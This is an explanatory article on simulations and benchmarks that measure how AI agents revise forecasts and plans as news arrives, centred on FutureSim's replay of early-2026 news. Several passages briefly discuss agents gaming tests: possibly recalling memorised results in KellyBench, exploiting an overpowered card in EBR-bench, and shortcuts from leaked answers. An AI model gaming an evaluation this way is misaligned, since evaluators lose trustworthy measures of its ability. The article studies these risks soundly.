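# Measuring how AI agents adapt to new information, using simulations grounded in real events

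## What it means for an agent to adapt, and why a simulation is used to test it

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal. People increasingly use agents for tasks during which the facts change. Researchers have therefore built simulated worlds in which information keeps arriving, and they score an agent on whether its beliefs, plans and timing change as they should. Some of these worlds use real news from the past, which the agent receives in its original order under a simulated calendar, seeing nothing from after the simulated date.

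Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, built a test of this kind out of 330 questions about world events. Here is how one of them goes. The simulated date is 24 December 2025, and the agent has to predict who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. It can search an archive of news articles up to that day. It names up to five people and gives each a probability. When it ends the day, the calendar moves on, new articles enter the archive, and the agent may revise its forecast or leave it alone. This continues for ten weeks of simulated time. The question resolves, meaning that the true answer becomes known, on 6 March 2026, and the answer is Balendra Shah. (That need not be the day of the swearing-in. The researchers date each resolution to the earliest day on which public evidence would have settled the matter.)

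Goel and colleagues' project page shows an undated forecast on this question from GPT 5.5, an OpenAI model. It gives Shah a probability of 0.34, Khagendra Sunar 0.18, Sushila Karki 0.12 and two others less, which leaves 0.23 for people it did not name. That may well be a good forecast for Christmas Eve, but it could look too cautious on the eve of resolution, with ten weeks of news to draw on. Judging whether the agent adapts well also requires the dates, the news available on each of them, and the forecasts made before and after this one.

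### The agent and what surrounds it

The software around the model, meaning its prompts, tools, memory and rules for starting and stopping, is called the harness. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses for programming, and Goel and colleagues ran four of the five models they tested in one or the other. The choice of harness affects the result. Qwen3.6 Plus and GLM 5.1 improved over the simulated months only after the researchers added memory tools and forecasting guidelines to the standard harness. A score therefore reflects the model and harness together, so "agent" here refers to both.

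A language model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. In a single FutureSim run, GPT 5.5 went through about 3,700 turns and 12.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than one window can hold. When the window fills, the harness compacts it by replacing older material with a shorter summary. An article about Nepal that the agent read in December may remain in February as a line in that summary, as a note in a file, or not at all. Some of what looks like stubbornness in an agent could therefore be the result of lost information.

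An agent's environment is everything outside it that it can observe or act on. For the Nepal question, that means the archive, the list of questions and the calendar. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The Nepal question tests prediction only because the outcome falls after the cutoff of every model in the experiment, whereas a model with a later cutoff might remember that the answer is Shah.

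An agent adapts when it changes its beliefs, plan or timing to fit new information while it is running, without retraining. Retraining alters the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The weights normally stay fixed during use, so the agent has to keep whatever it has learned since its training cutoff in its context window or its notes. Weights can also be updated during use. Goel and colleagues kept their own agents' weights fixed, but they hope others will use FutureSim to study methods that adjust the weights as the news comes in.

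### Noticing, interpreting and revising

Suppose two Nepalese parties announce a joint candidate in January. To adapt, an agent would first have to come across the news, then work out how much the pact changes Shah's chances, if at all. It would then have to act on that conclusion by submitting new probabilities and perhaps planning to check again once nominations close.

This division is older than language-model agents. In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) considered machines such as an underwater vehicle that strays from familiar coastal waters into a region with unfamiliar currents and kelp. Langley argued that such a machine needs, besides the ability to do its ordinary job, a monitoring element that compares observations with expectations, a diagnostic element that generates and weighs possible causes, and a repair element that corrects the faulty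 expertise. Langley was describing lasting revisions and explicitly excluded short-term adaptation, so the scheme only partly applies here. A forecaster who moves Shah from 34% to 50% has repaired one belief and may have learned nothing general about Nepalese politics. But in both cases the steps come in the same order, and a system can be good at one and bad at another.

FutureSim's headline scores combine the steps, so a poor final forecast on Nepal could come from a failure at any of them. The logs show agents failing at different steps. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then kept ending the day until the simulation was over. They never got as far as reading the news, and the researchers had to add prompts encouraging them to update. Other agents kept working but failed at interpretation, treating explanations they had earlier written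 into memory as settled fact and becoming overconfident. An agent can also lag through no fault of its own, because it cannot notice information its environment lacks. On the Nepal question, GPT 5.5's revisions followed the odds on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, with a slight lag. Goel and colleagues attribute the lag to the archive, which is less fresh than the traders' information and contains no social media posts.

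An experimenter has to intervene to separate the steps. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) takes a computer task that an agent can solve and changes one thing the solution relied on, such as by making a folder read-only, while keeping the goal the same. It then runs the changed task again with the change described in the instructions. If the agent now succeeds, the obstacle was identifying the change; if it still fails, it could not cope even with a change it knew about. Disclosure recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. In the logs, however, agents often came across evidence of the change on their own and failed to work out what it meant. "Noticing" can therefore mean either seeing the evidence or recognising it as evidence, and agents seem to have more trouble with recognition.

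Other designs isolate other parts of adaptation. In one experiment, Goel and colleagues gave every agent the same bad starting forecasts to separate differences in how agents revise from differences in what they initially knew. ReLiveGym, a replay test from October 2026, concerns timing.

### Why a simulation

A fixed set of questions, each put to the agent once, cannot reveal any of this. Two agents that both give Shah 60% on 1 February get the same score for that day, even if one settled on 60% at the start and never looked again while the other began at 15% and climbed as reports came in. Giving the agent fresh articles with each question does not help much, because whoever compiled the set has already decided which question deserves attention, on which day and on what evidence, and an adaptive agent should make those decisions itself.

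An agent may be able to interpret the evidence on a question when asked about it, but still neglect that question when nobody asks. When Goel and colleagues put each question separately to GPT 5.5 one day before it resolved, its top answer was right more often than after the full simulation, where the same agent had to keep hundreds of forecasts up to date. Its probabilities, however, were no better overall when it was asked separately.

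Researchers could instead watch agents at work in live deployments, such as Anthropic's Project Vend, in which its Claude model ran a small shop. Goel and colleagues grant that these are the most realistic option, but they also call them slow and expensive, mention safety concerns, and point out that nobody can repeat them exactly for a second model. Following the Nepal question live, for example, takes ten weeks, and afterwards nobody can find out what the agent would have done with a better memory, because the new run would begin after the result was known. Live forecasting contests have the same limitation. In a replay, the researcher can reset the date to 24 December and run the agent again.

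Resetting also makes it possible to run ablations, which are reruns with one component removed to see what it contributed. For example, Goel and colleagues stopped adding daily news and left GPT 5.5 with only the archive from the first day. Its final accuracy was about seven percentage points lower, which is decent evidence that it uses the incoming news in ordinary runs. Similarly, Langley preferred simulators because the real world offers few chances to introduce a change on purpose. In a simulator, researchers can mark on a graph when the change happened, watch performance fall and recover, and measure separately how long the agent took to detect the change and how fast it improved afterwards.

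FutureSim is a grounded, open-ended simulation. It is grounded because its changes come from records of real events rather than from a designer's rules or another model's idea of what might happen. It is open-ended because the agent decides what to work on, when and how. Given that freedom, agents may do very little. Qwen3.6 Plus, in its standard harness, registered forecasts on only 36.7% of the questions. Grounding limits which tasks can be simulated, because the recorded events must stay valid whatever the agent does. This holds for forecasting, since a forecast about Nepal has no effect on Nepal. If the agent were running a candidate's campaign, no archive could show what its decisions would have led to.

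### Earlier tests ordered by time

The idea of testing language models chronologically came from a concern that their training data goes out of date. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained models on text up to September 2017 and tested them on articles from 2018 and 2019. For comparison, they trained identical models on the same amount of text, including some from the test years. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity was 6% to 16% higher for the models trained only on older text, depending on the collection of texts, and the gap grew as the test articles got further from the training period. Larger models deteriorated in the same way.

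Their remedy was to keep updating the weights on new text, which counts as retraining under the distinction above. But one of their measurements shows adaptation during use on a small scale. They looked at words that were rare or absent in the training data, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in the 2018 Skripal poisoning. Perplexity was about 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article. The second time, it was 76 if the first appearance was still in the model's context window, and above 2,700 if it wasn't. The weights didn't change, so the improvement depended on the earlier appearance still being in the context window. An agent whose context has been compacted faces a similar difficulty in February with what it read about Nepal in December.

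*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to five dated datasets, including yearbook photographs, satellite images and hospital records. It compared 13 training methods and found that performance dropped by an average of 20% between data from the training period and later data. No method closed this gap. Besides a single split between past and future, it included a test in which the model moves through a stream of data and is evaluated on the next few periods at each step, which resembles replay in form. However, the models only classified the data they were given, and they changed only through further training. The set-up did not let them search for information, or hold a belief and reconsider it.

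### What good human forecasters do

The best evidence on what works for beliefs that change over weeks comes from studies of people. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament on questions much like the Nepal one. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed 743 participants and 199 events from its first two years in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, and reported that how often participants updated their beliefs was among the key predictors of accuracy.

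*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) uses data from all four years to examine how people update as well as how often. It covers 515 forecasters who worked alone on 481 questions and could revise whenever they liked. The median question stayed open for 81 days. The researchers calculated how many distinct forecasts each person made per question, how large the average change was, and how often the person confirmed a forecast by re-entering the same number. Someone who enters 25%, 25% again, 45% and then 9% has made three distinct forecasts and one confirmation, with an average change of 28 percentage points. To avoid circularity, the researchers measured these habits on a random half of the questions and accuracy on the other half.

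Accuracy here is the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities. In the tournament's version it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and on a yes-or-no question a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.5. Splitting the forecasters at the median on both habits gave these averages:

| | Small steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent updates | 0.292 | 0.374 |
| Infrequent updates | 0.394 | 0.432 |

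The rest of the analysis suggests that small steps do not in themselves make forecasts accurate. People who moved in small steps were already more accurate with their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters did not start out more accurate, but they improved as the question went on. Atanasov and colleagues also recomputed everyone's forecasts with smaller and larger steps. Shrinking the steps by up to 30% made the final Brier scores as much as 4% worse, while stretching them by 20 to 30% improved the scores by about 0.3%, which suggests that the typical forecaster, if anything, reacted slightly too little.

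The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. The training covered base rates and combining sources, but gave no general advice to revise forecasts in small steps. Trained forecasters were more accurate, and their steps were 12% smaller on average. The researchers estimate that the smaller steps account for 29% of the gain in accuracy, with a margin of error from 9% to 55%.

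Goel and colleagues overstate this line of research when they cite it for the claim that expert forecasters update continuously and that this leads to more accurate forecasts. The average participant made only two forecasts per question, the original and one revision. Among the tournament's elite "superforecasters", who averaged about five, the relationship between update frequency and accuracy was no longer statistically significant. Updating more often probably helps less once a person already updates often, and an agent that revises every day is well beyond the range where the human evidence is strong.

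Small revisions are not always right either. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where a single event can change everything, as in professional sport. Sport makes up 75 of FutureSim's 330 questions. The same warning may well apply to the Nepal question, at least in its last days, when one election result could justify a jump from 50% to near certainty. The number and size of an agent's revisions can help explain its score, but it would be a mistake to reward the agent for either.

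## Choosing where the changes in the test world come from

The changes in a test world can come from a record of past events, live events, a script, or the rules of a game. None of these sources does well on all five criteria for choosing one: how closely the test world resembles the one the agent will work in, whether a researcher can run the same test twice, whether the agent's actions have effects, how much a run costs, and whether the model may have seen the answers in training.

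### Worlds made of real events

FutureSim replays a record of real events, and its agents make forecasts from a growing archive of news. Goel and colleagues report how often the top answer was right, along with a Brier skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for making no forecasts. GPT 5.5 did best, with the right top answer on 25% of the questions. In their standard harnesses, the open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) scored below zero, worse than if they had made no forecasts. A run cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus, plus up to $50 for a second model to grade the answers. The researchers ran GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on subscriptions of about $220 a month, and think that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much.

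The alternative to replaying events is to test agents on them live. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange where people buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each agent received current prices and a list of its holdings. It could then search the web, write notes, and buy or sell. Its score was the value of its account, with every holding priced at what it would fetch if sold immediately. Between 12 January and 9 March 2026 all six lost money on Kalshi, from 16.0% for GLM 4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. From 9 February they also traded on Polymarket, where they could pick from the whole exchange instead of a set list, and there they lost only 1.1% on average. (One of the six made no trades on Polymarket, which helped the average.)

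Agents can't rely on remembered answers in a live market, because the outcomes don't exist yet, but nobody can rerun the market to test new models. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 became available, Zhang and colleagues could enter them only for the last three days, and with simulated money. They warn against comparing those results with those of the original six. Rankings also depend on when the test stops. Grok 4.20 was in the lead on 14 February, with a loss of 4.4%, but by 9 March it had lost 20.0%. Account value is also an imprecise measure of what an agent believes. It depends on the timing and size of the agent's trades and its willingness to take risks, as well as the accuracy of its probabilities, so an agent can forecast well and still lose money.

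*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) keeps the betting but replays past events. The agent starts the 2023–24 English Premier League season with a bankroll and proceeds one matchday at a time. On each matchday, it sees the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds, writes code to build a statistical model, and places at least one bet. It then receives the results and player statistics. The reward for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, so the rewards for the season add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting one.

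KellyBench is named after John Kelly, who showed in 1956 that a bettor who maximises expected log-wealth also maximises long-run growth. At even odds, this means staking a share of the bankroll equal to the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Suppose a team's true chance of winning is 60% and the odds imply 50%. A bettor who believes 60% stakes a fifth of the bankroll each time, and the bankroll grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. A bettor who believes 75% stakes half, and the bankroll shrinks by about 3% per bet, despite the bettor having picked the right side. In general, a Kelly bettor's money grows only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. Closer here means a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Bookmakers also build in a margin, about 5.3% in KellyBench, so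 a bettor has to beat the market by enough to cover it.

None of the five models made money on average over five runs each. GPT-5.4 lost 7.9% and Kimi K2.5 lost 89.6%. Three of the 25 runs ended in profit and six in bankruptcy. A person with two years' experience with football models, given a week to build one, made 5.1%. This is weak evidence that people are better, because the person placed 39 bets in one season, and their own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money.

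Most runs in KellyBench fitted a model at the start and never updated it, although new data arrived after every matchday. The final balance alone would not reveal this. Runs that kept adapting lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs that never adapted. But the adaptive runs that Grady and colleagues describe came from the two strongest models, so much of the difference may reflect general ability.

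The season had also ended before the knowledge cutoff of every model in the experiment. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it remembered the score of Burnley against Manchester City but had to rely on its statistical model instead. Grady and colleagues tell agents to follow a rules-based strategy and threaten to confiscate the bankroll of any that don't. They argue that the poor returns make cheating unlikely. That seems right for these models, but the argument weakens as returns improve, because a profitable agent might have learned to bet well or might just remember more results. The test also costs about $2,000 a run for a model of GPT-5.4's class, much more than FutureSim cost with cheap models.

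### Worlds with invented rules

In a game, the designer decides how the world responds, so the agent's actions can affect what happens next. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced small visual games without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do and how to win, and each new level adds something to what it has learned. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for these games, describes the scoring. A completed level earns full credit if the agent used as many actions as first-time human players, up to 115% if it used fewer, and less if it used more. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more.

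The launch paper called ARC-AGI-3 the only unsaturated benchmark of general agentic intelligence as of March 2026. It is now saturated. *Results*, a running list from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, has GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Part of the jump came from a change of harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-5.6's 7.8% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, while the widely quoted 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra came from one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which is still a large rise from 7.8% in about two months. With the other harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median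 human on 96% of levels. The best standard-harness run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000.

Because that change is so fast, the betting losses reported by Zhang and colleagues and by Grady and colleagues may be a poor guide to how today's agents would perform. The two groups tested models from late 2025 and early 2026.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested agents on Earthborne Rangers, a long card-based board game it chose because few people play it. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), agents played the same opening segment 10 or 30 times and took notes as they went. Their scores stayed flat, far below the 20 of 21 objectives that an experienced human reached.

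That finding is out of date too. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's current page, describes a better measure of learning. An agent now plays eight practice games and then two scored ones, and its result is the better of the two scores. Epoch compares this with a separate run in which the same model plays only the two scored games. In July the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice than without in one setting, and other leading models two or three more. Frontier models' average scores have also passed the human median. That median comes from an experiment with 15 recruits paid $30 an hour, two of whom dropped out.

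Games have their own weakness, because a designer's rules can contain shortcuts. According to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI banned the card because it let players bypass much of the planning that the test is supposed to measure. This kind of fix requires control over the rules, so a researcher replaying real news can drop a bad question but can't change how an election works.

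Authored scenarios resemble games in this respect. In Gaia2, for instance, people wrote the scenarios in which an agent uses phone apps. An author can create exactly the change a researcher wants to study and choose when it happens, but the scenario contains only the kinds of change its author thought of.

| Source of change | Likeness to the real world | Same test twice? | Do actions have effects? | Cost | Could the model know the answers? |
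|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed news (FutureSim) | High, for forecasting | Yes, until newer models have trained on the period | No | About $50–150 a run for cheaper models, plus grading | Not if events fall after its cutoff |
| Live markets (Prediction Arena) | Highest | No | Yes, though tiny | $1,600–3,100 lost per agent on Kalshi, plus model use and a two-month wait | No |
| Replayed betting (KellyBench) | High, within one sport | Yes | Only on the agent's own bankroll | About $2,000 a run for a strong model | Yes |
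| Games (ARC-AGI-3, EBR-bench) | Low | Yes | Yes | $19,000–26,000 for GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 scores | Unlikely at first, but developers can train for them |
| Authored scenarios (Gaia2) | Depends on the author | Yes | Yes, within the author's rules | Mostly writing and checking | Unlikely while they stay private |

### The condition that makes replay possible

A replay is valid only if the recorded events would have happened in the same way whatever the agent did. Forecasts like the one about Nepal's prime minister meet this no-effect condition. Agents can influence one another without breaking it. Goel and colleagues ran three copies of one model and showed each copy the group's combined forecast. The copies drifted towards agreement, but this had no effect on the events they were forecasting.

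Whether bets and trades meet the condition depends on their size. KellyBench settles every bet at the recorded odds, however large the stake. Kimi K2.5 once accidentally bet about £250, nearly all it had left, on Burnley against Luton. The stake is shown as about £114,000 because Grady and colleagues rescaled the sums for display; the agents started the season with £220. A real bookmaker might well have refused a £114,000 bet or changed the odds, but it's reasonable to assume that a £250 bet would be accepted at the recorded odds. An investment firm that wanted to know how an agent would handle £100 million couldn't rely on the same kind of replay, because the agent's orders would move the prices it was reacting to.

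Zhang and colleagues had a related problem with sums far too small to move a market. They capped each position at 15% of the account, or $1,500 at the start, but the exchange still often rejected orders because nobody would take the other side at the agent's price. In their simulated trading, every order went through. A replay that records prices but not the orders behind them also lets an agent make trades it couldn't have made at the time.

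The condition fails completely when the agent's job is to influence people. In a negotiation, the other side's second offer depends on how the agent answered the first, but the record contains only the reply to what the real negotiator said. A public warning is harder still to assess. If an agent warns in January that a dam is likely to fail in March, engineers may reinforce the dam in response, and it holds. A scoring rule based only on the outcome would then count a useful forecast as a bad one.

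Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named the general problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome it is about. It can become less likely to come true, as with the dam, or more likely, as when a respected forecast that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money. Goel and colleagues name performative settings as a limit of FutureSim. The same question can be performative or not, depending on how people use the forecast. An estimate of Shah's chances that stays in a researcher's log has no effect on the election. If a widely read forecaster published the same estimate in January, donors and rival parties might act on it, and the archive from 2026 couldn't show what they would have done.

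### FutureSim's comparison with its rivals

Goel and colleagues compare eleven benchmarks, including FutureSim, in a table with four yes-or-no columns: world reasoning, reproducible, tests adaptation and open-ended. FutureSim is the only benchmark with a yes in all four. A fifth column gives the largest number of actions reported for a single run.

In this comparison, a benchmark counts as open-ended if it leaves the agent to work out what to do, instead of setting it one fully specified task. FutureSim meets this definition in a fairly narrow sense. The agent gets a list of 330 questions, a fixed scoring rule and two actions that affect the simulation, and it decides which questions to work on, when, and what to read. The Polymarket half of Prediction Arena is classed as open-ended too, although there the agent has to find its own questions across an entire exchange. ARC-AGI-3 is also classed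 as open-ended, even though ARC Prize describes the games' mechanics and goals as closed-ended.

By their definition, a benchmark tests adaptation if agents "can benefit from sequentially learning across tasks". FutureSim qualifies because some questions resolve while others remain open, so an agent can learn from its early mistakes. But the definition leaves out responding to a change within a single task, which is a large part of what most people would mean by adaptation and most of what an agent does when it revises its Nepal forecast. They mark Gaia2 as not testing adaptation, although the title of its paper calls its environments "dynamic and asynchronous". Gaia2 would probably qualify under a definition based on whether the facts change while the agent is working.

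The other two columns, world reasoning and reproducibility, have no stated definition, and FutureSim's unique position depends on them. ARC-AGI-3, KellyBench and BALROG, a collection of video games, each have a no only under world reasoning. Prediction Arena has one only under reproducibility. KellyBench's no is the hardest to defend, because it replays real matches with real odds, and sport makes up nearly a quarter of FutureSim's questions. Goel and colleagues explain elsewhere that KellyBench is about building statistical models for one sport, while FutureSim covers many kinds of world event. This difference in breadth is real, but it is a matter of degree.

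FutureSim's "yes" for reproducibility also applies only to models whose training data predates the events it replays. Anyone can rerun the first three months of 2026 with the models that Goel and colleagues tested. A newer model, trained on text from that spring, needs new questions, so its score will come from a different set of events. The researchers plan to keep updating the questions and the archive for this reason. EBR-bench and ARC-AGI-3 can give every new model the same games, but developers may train their models for those games.

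The table lists 4,000 actions for FutureSim, fewer than for ARC-AGI-3 (7,800) or BALROG (100,000). But the number of actions is a poor guide to how long a stretch of events an agent has to follow. KellyBench covers a whole football season in 1,000 actions, while FutureSim uses four times as many for three months of news.

### Matching the world to the question

A workable rule is to choose the most realistic test world that can respond to the actions the agent will take in use. If the agent will only forecast, and its forecasts won't affect the outcome, replayed news from after the model's cutoff is the best choice, because researchers can rerun it to learn why one agent did better than another. If the agent will make small trades or bets, a replay is good enough for comparing designs, but researchers should then test the chosen design live with a little real money to see whether its orders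 go through. If the agent will negotiate, give public warnings or move large sums, a record of past events can't show the consequences of its actions. The evaluator then needs a game or an authored world, and should treat a good score as evidence of a skill rather than a prediction of results on the job.

The one exception to this rule is testing whether an agent can learn something entirely new to it. Realism interferes with this test because a model's training data already contains a great deal about almost any country or politician in the news. An obscure game works better, and EBR-bench's comparison of agents with and without practice is a good example of how to score the results.

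## Building a test world from dated news and records

A test world like FutureSim needs an archive of dated documents, a clock, questions with known answers, a few permitted actions, and a rule for what the agent learns when a question resolves. Preparing the questions takes most of the work, and how researchers choose them can bias the test.

### The archive and the clock

FutureSim's archive comes from Common Crawl News, a public collection of news pages that crawlers copied when they found them. Each copy stays the same even if the newspaper later edits the page, so it preserves what a reader could have known at the time. After removing duplicates, Goel and colleagues had 7.36 million articles from 141 sources, dated from January 2023 to March 2026. About 7.12 million are available when the simulation starts on 24 December 2025, and 244,000 more arrive over 88 simulated days.

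That works out at about 2,800 new articles a day, down from an average of about 6,500 over the previous three years. One likely reason is that news organisations have been blocking crawlers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from which FutureSim adapts its question-writing method, reports that Reuters and the Associated Press have barred even Common Crawl, and that many other established outlets have disallowed crawling since 2025. The simulated months may therefore contain much less news than the real ones did.

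The same collection can support a denser archive. For *Forecast-Dojo*, a replay test built on prediction-market questions, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) processed all 15 monthly releases from March 2025 to May 2026. They kept 18.8 million English-language articles, about 41,000 a day, and dropped 5.6 million whose headline had already appeared within the same week. Removing repeats matters because each search returns only a few passages. FutureSim's search tool returns five at a time, so one agency report reprinted by five newspapers could fill all five places.

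Every article also needs a date, which determines when the agent may see it. Ye and colleagues used the publication date from the page's metadata when available (58.6% of articles), then the date the page was last modified (28.3%), and otherwise the date the crawler copied it (13.1%).

Each time the agent ends a day, FutureSim's software adds the next day's articles, updates the list of questions and reports any that have resolved. The standard set-up doesn't limit how much an agent does in a day, so it can take 100 steps on Monday and none on Tuesday.

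### Actions and feedback

The environment defines only two actions, submitting a forecast and moving to the next day. Searching, taking notes and writing code depend on the agent and its harness. The agent can read a table with one row per question, showing the question's background, the rule for settling it, its resolution date and the agent's latest forecast. Each of the 330 questions is open from the first day until it resolves.

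FutureSim gives agents some help by showing them each question's resolution date, since they can save their effort for the day before. Election dates are public anyway, but a real forecaster wouldn't know in advance on which day a minister's resignation or a ceasefire would settle a question.

A forecast consists of up to five answers in the agent's own words, with probabilities that add up to 1 or less. A second model, DeepSeek V3.2, judges whether each answer means the same as the true one. It accepts an answer that is more specific than the recorded one ("David Raya" for "Raya") and rejects a vaguer one ("a goalkeeper"). The researchers set the limit of five answers because a full run needs more than 10,000 of these comparisons. The agent gets no list of candidates, so it has to think of Balendra Shah before it can give him a probability.

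When a question resolves, the true answer appears in the table and the agent learns its score. The answers to 122 questions become known in January, to another 92 in February, and to the last 116 in March. By the end of January, an agent has enough answers to discover, for example, that only half of the things it called 80% likely happened, and it can lower its forecasts for the 208 questions still open.

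Forecast-Dojo never reveals an outcome to the agent. Each forecast starts in a fresh conversation. In one version of the test, the agent carries over nothing from earlier dates, and in another it keeps only a notebook about that one question. Ye and colleagues can therefore study how a forecast changes with the evidence, but not whether an agent learns from having been wrong.

### Turning articles into questions

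Chandak and colleagues give a language model a news article and ask for up to three questions that the article answers, worded as if nobody knew the answer yet. For instance, a Guardian live blog from 17 July 2025 became a question about who would be Ukraine's new prime minister by that date (the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko). Each question comes with background, a rule for settling it, and a short answer copied word for word from the article. A different model then rejects any question that the article doesn't settle, that isn't about the future, or that has more than one right answer. If several questions from one article survive, it keeps the best.

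Chandak and colleagues used this method to make training data and kept only 7% of the questions the first model wrote. The model produced 744,963 questions from 248,321 articles, and 60% of them failed the checks. Keeping one question per article left 157,260. More than 40% of these contained the answer in their own text, despite instructions not to include it, so the second model rewrote the offending phrases and a simple text search caught those it had missed. The researchers also removed questions with unsuitable types of answer and questions about events before 2024, which left 52,183.

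To test whether the filtering helped, they also trained the same small model on three versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions without the leaked answers made it better, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave even higher accuracy. *Curating the Future*, the version of the paper published at the 2026 ICML conference, explains that unfiltered questions teach the model shortcuts. In a test, leaked answers would inflate scores, because an agent could find the answer in the question's background and get credit for predicting it.

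With enough filtering, machine-written questions seem about as sound as human-written ones. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that 3.9% of the questions from its automated system would have to be annulled, with a margin of error from 1.1% to 8.4%, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site.

### FutureSim's filters, from 10,000 articles to 330 questions

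Goel and colleagues started with more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles from the first quarter of 2026 and ended with 330 questions, about one for every 30 articles. They chose Al Jazeera because it was the best source they found whose articles they could freely obtain. International politics and diplomacy make up 28% of the questions, war 24%, sport 23%, crime and justice 8%, US politics 6%, and disasters 4%. The remaining 8% covers all other topics, including business, technology, health and science. The researchers report these shares only for the final set, so readers can only infer each filter's effect on the mix of topics from how the filter works.

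The format checks come first. They catch leaked answers, badly formed questions and unsuitable types of answer. In Chandak and colleagues' recipe, the answer has to be something like a name or a place, not a number. In their training data, this filter removed more than half of the questions that reached it. The restriction makes grading easier, but it rules out inflation figures, vote shares and death tolls, which probably helps explain why business and economics are so scarce in FutureSim.

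The next step moves each resolution date to the earliest day someone could have inferred the answer. Goel and colleagues have models such as GPT 5.5 search the web for the answer and for that day. One candidate question was which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting about measles on 13 April 2026. The answer, Mexico, appeared in an official notice on 16 January. But GPT 5.5 concluded that it could have been inferred by 11 November 2025, when Canada had just lost its measles-free status and only the United States and Mexico were still approaching the limit of 12 months of local transmission. That was before the simulation began, so the researchers discarded the question. When the inferred day falls inside the simulated period, they keep the question and close it earlier.

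The filter makes the set harder because, without it, an agent could look up some answers in the archive while the questions were still officially open. It probably also raises the share of sports questions, since match results can't be known in advance, whereas appointments, venues and lists of countries under review often become clear before they are announced.

This filter's weakness is that the model judges in hindsight what was foreseeable. GPT 5.5 judged the measles answer to be strongly determined by November, which is weaker than certain. A forecaster who had read the same evidence and given Mexico 85% would have done what the test is supposed to reward. The filter may therefore remove some of the questions where careful inference helps most.

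Goel and colleagues also remove questions that a model can answer confidently using only search results from before June 2025. These tend to be questions where little has changed, such as who runs a stable company. Removing them makes the set harder and shifts it towards fast-moving topics like war and diplomacy. As a result, the status quo probably prevails less often in FutureSim than in life, so an agent that sensibly expects most things to stay the same will look worse than it should.

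The last filter removes questions that models still get wrong in April 2026, after the events have happened and with full access to the web, which makes the set easier. If a model can't find the answer under these conditions, the recorded answer may well be wrong. But some of these questions may concern events that few outlets covered, so the filter also favours prominent stories.

The resulting set is still very hard. Goel and colleagues looked at the final top answers of the four best models, using their improved harness. All four missed the same 229 of the 330 questions and got the same 33 right. Any comparison of their accuracy therefore depends on the other 68, about a fifth of the set, although the models' probabilities can differ on all 330. It's also unclear how many of the 229 anyone could have predicted, because the filters test whether a model can find the answer on the web afterwards,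 not whether the archive held useful evidence beforehand.

### Questions written by someone who knows the answer

Every FutureSim question comes from an article reporting that something happened, which creates a bias that filtering cannot remove. DeepSeek V4 Pro often gave some probability to outcomes like "no new appointment" and lost points for it. This hedge is reasonable in real life, since governments often postpone appointments, but it will almost never be right in FutureSim because a question about who got a job is written only if someone was appointed.

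Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, call a benchmark outcome-blind if it avoids choosing events after the fact. They wrote most of their 287 questions from calendars and news published before the forecast date, 1 July 2026, and took 33 from Polymarket. One question is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the previous quarter. A fixed rule sets such thresholds from earlier data, so the outcome can't influence them, and "no" is a real possibility. (The researchers acknowledge that they wrote some questions in the first release with the outcomes visible.)

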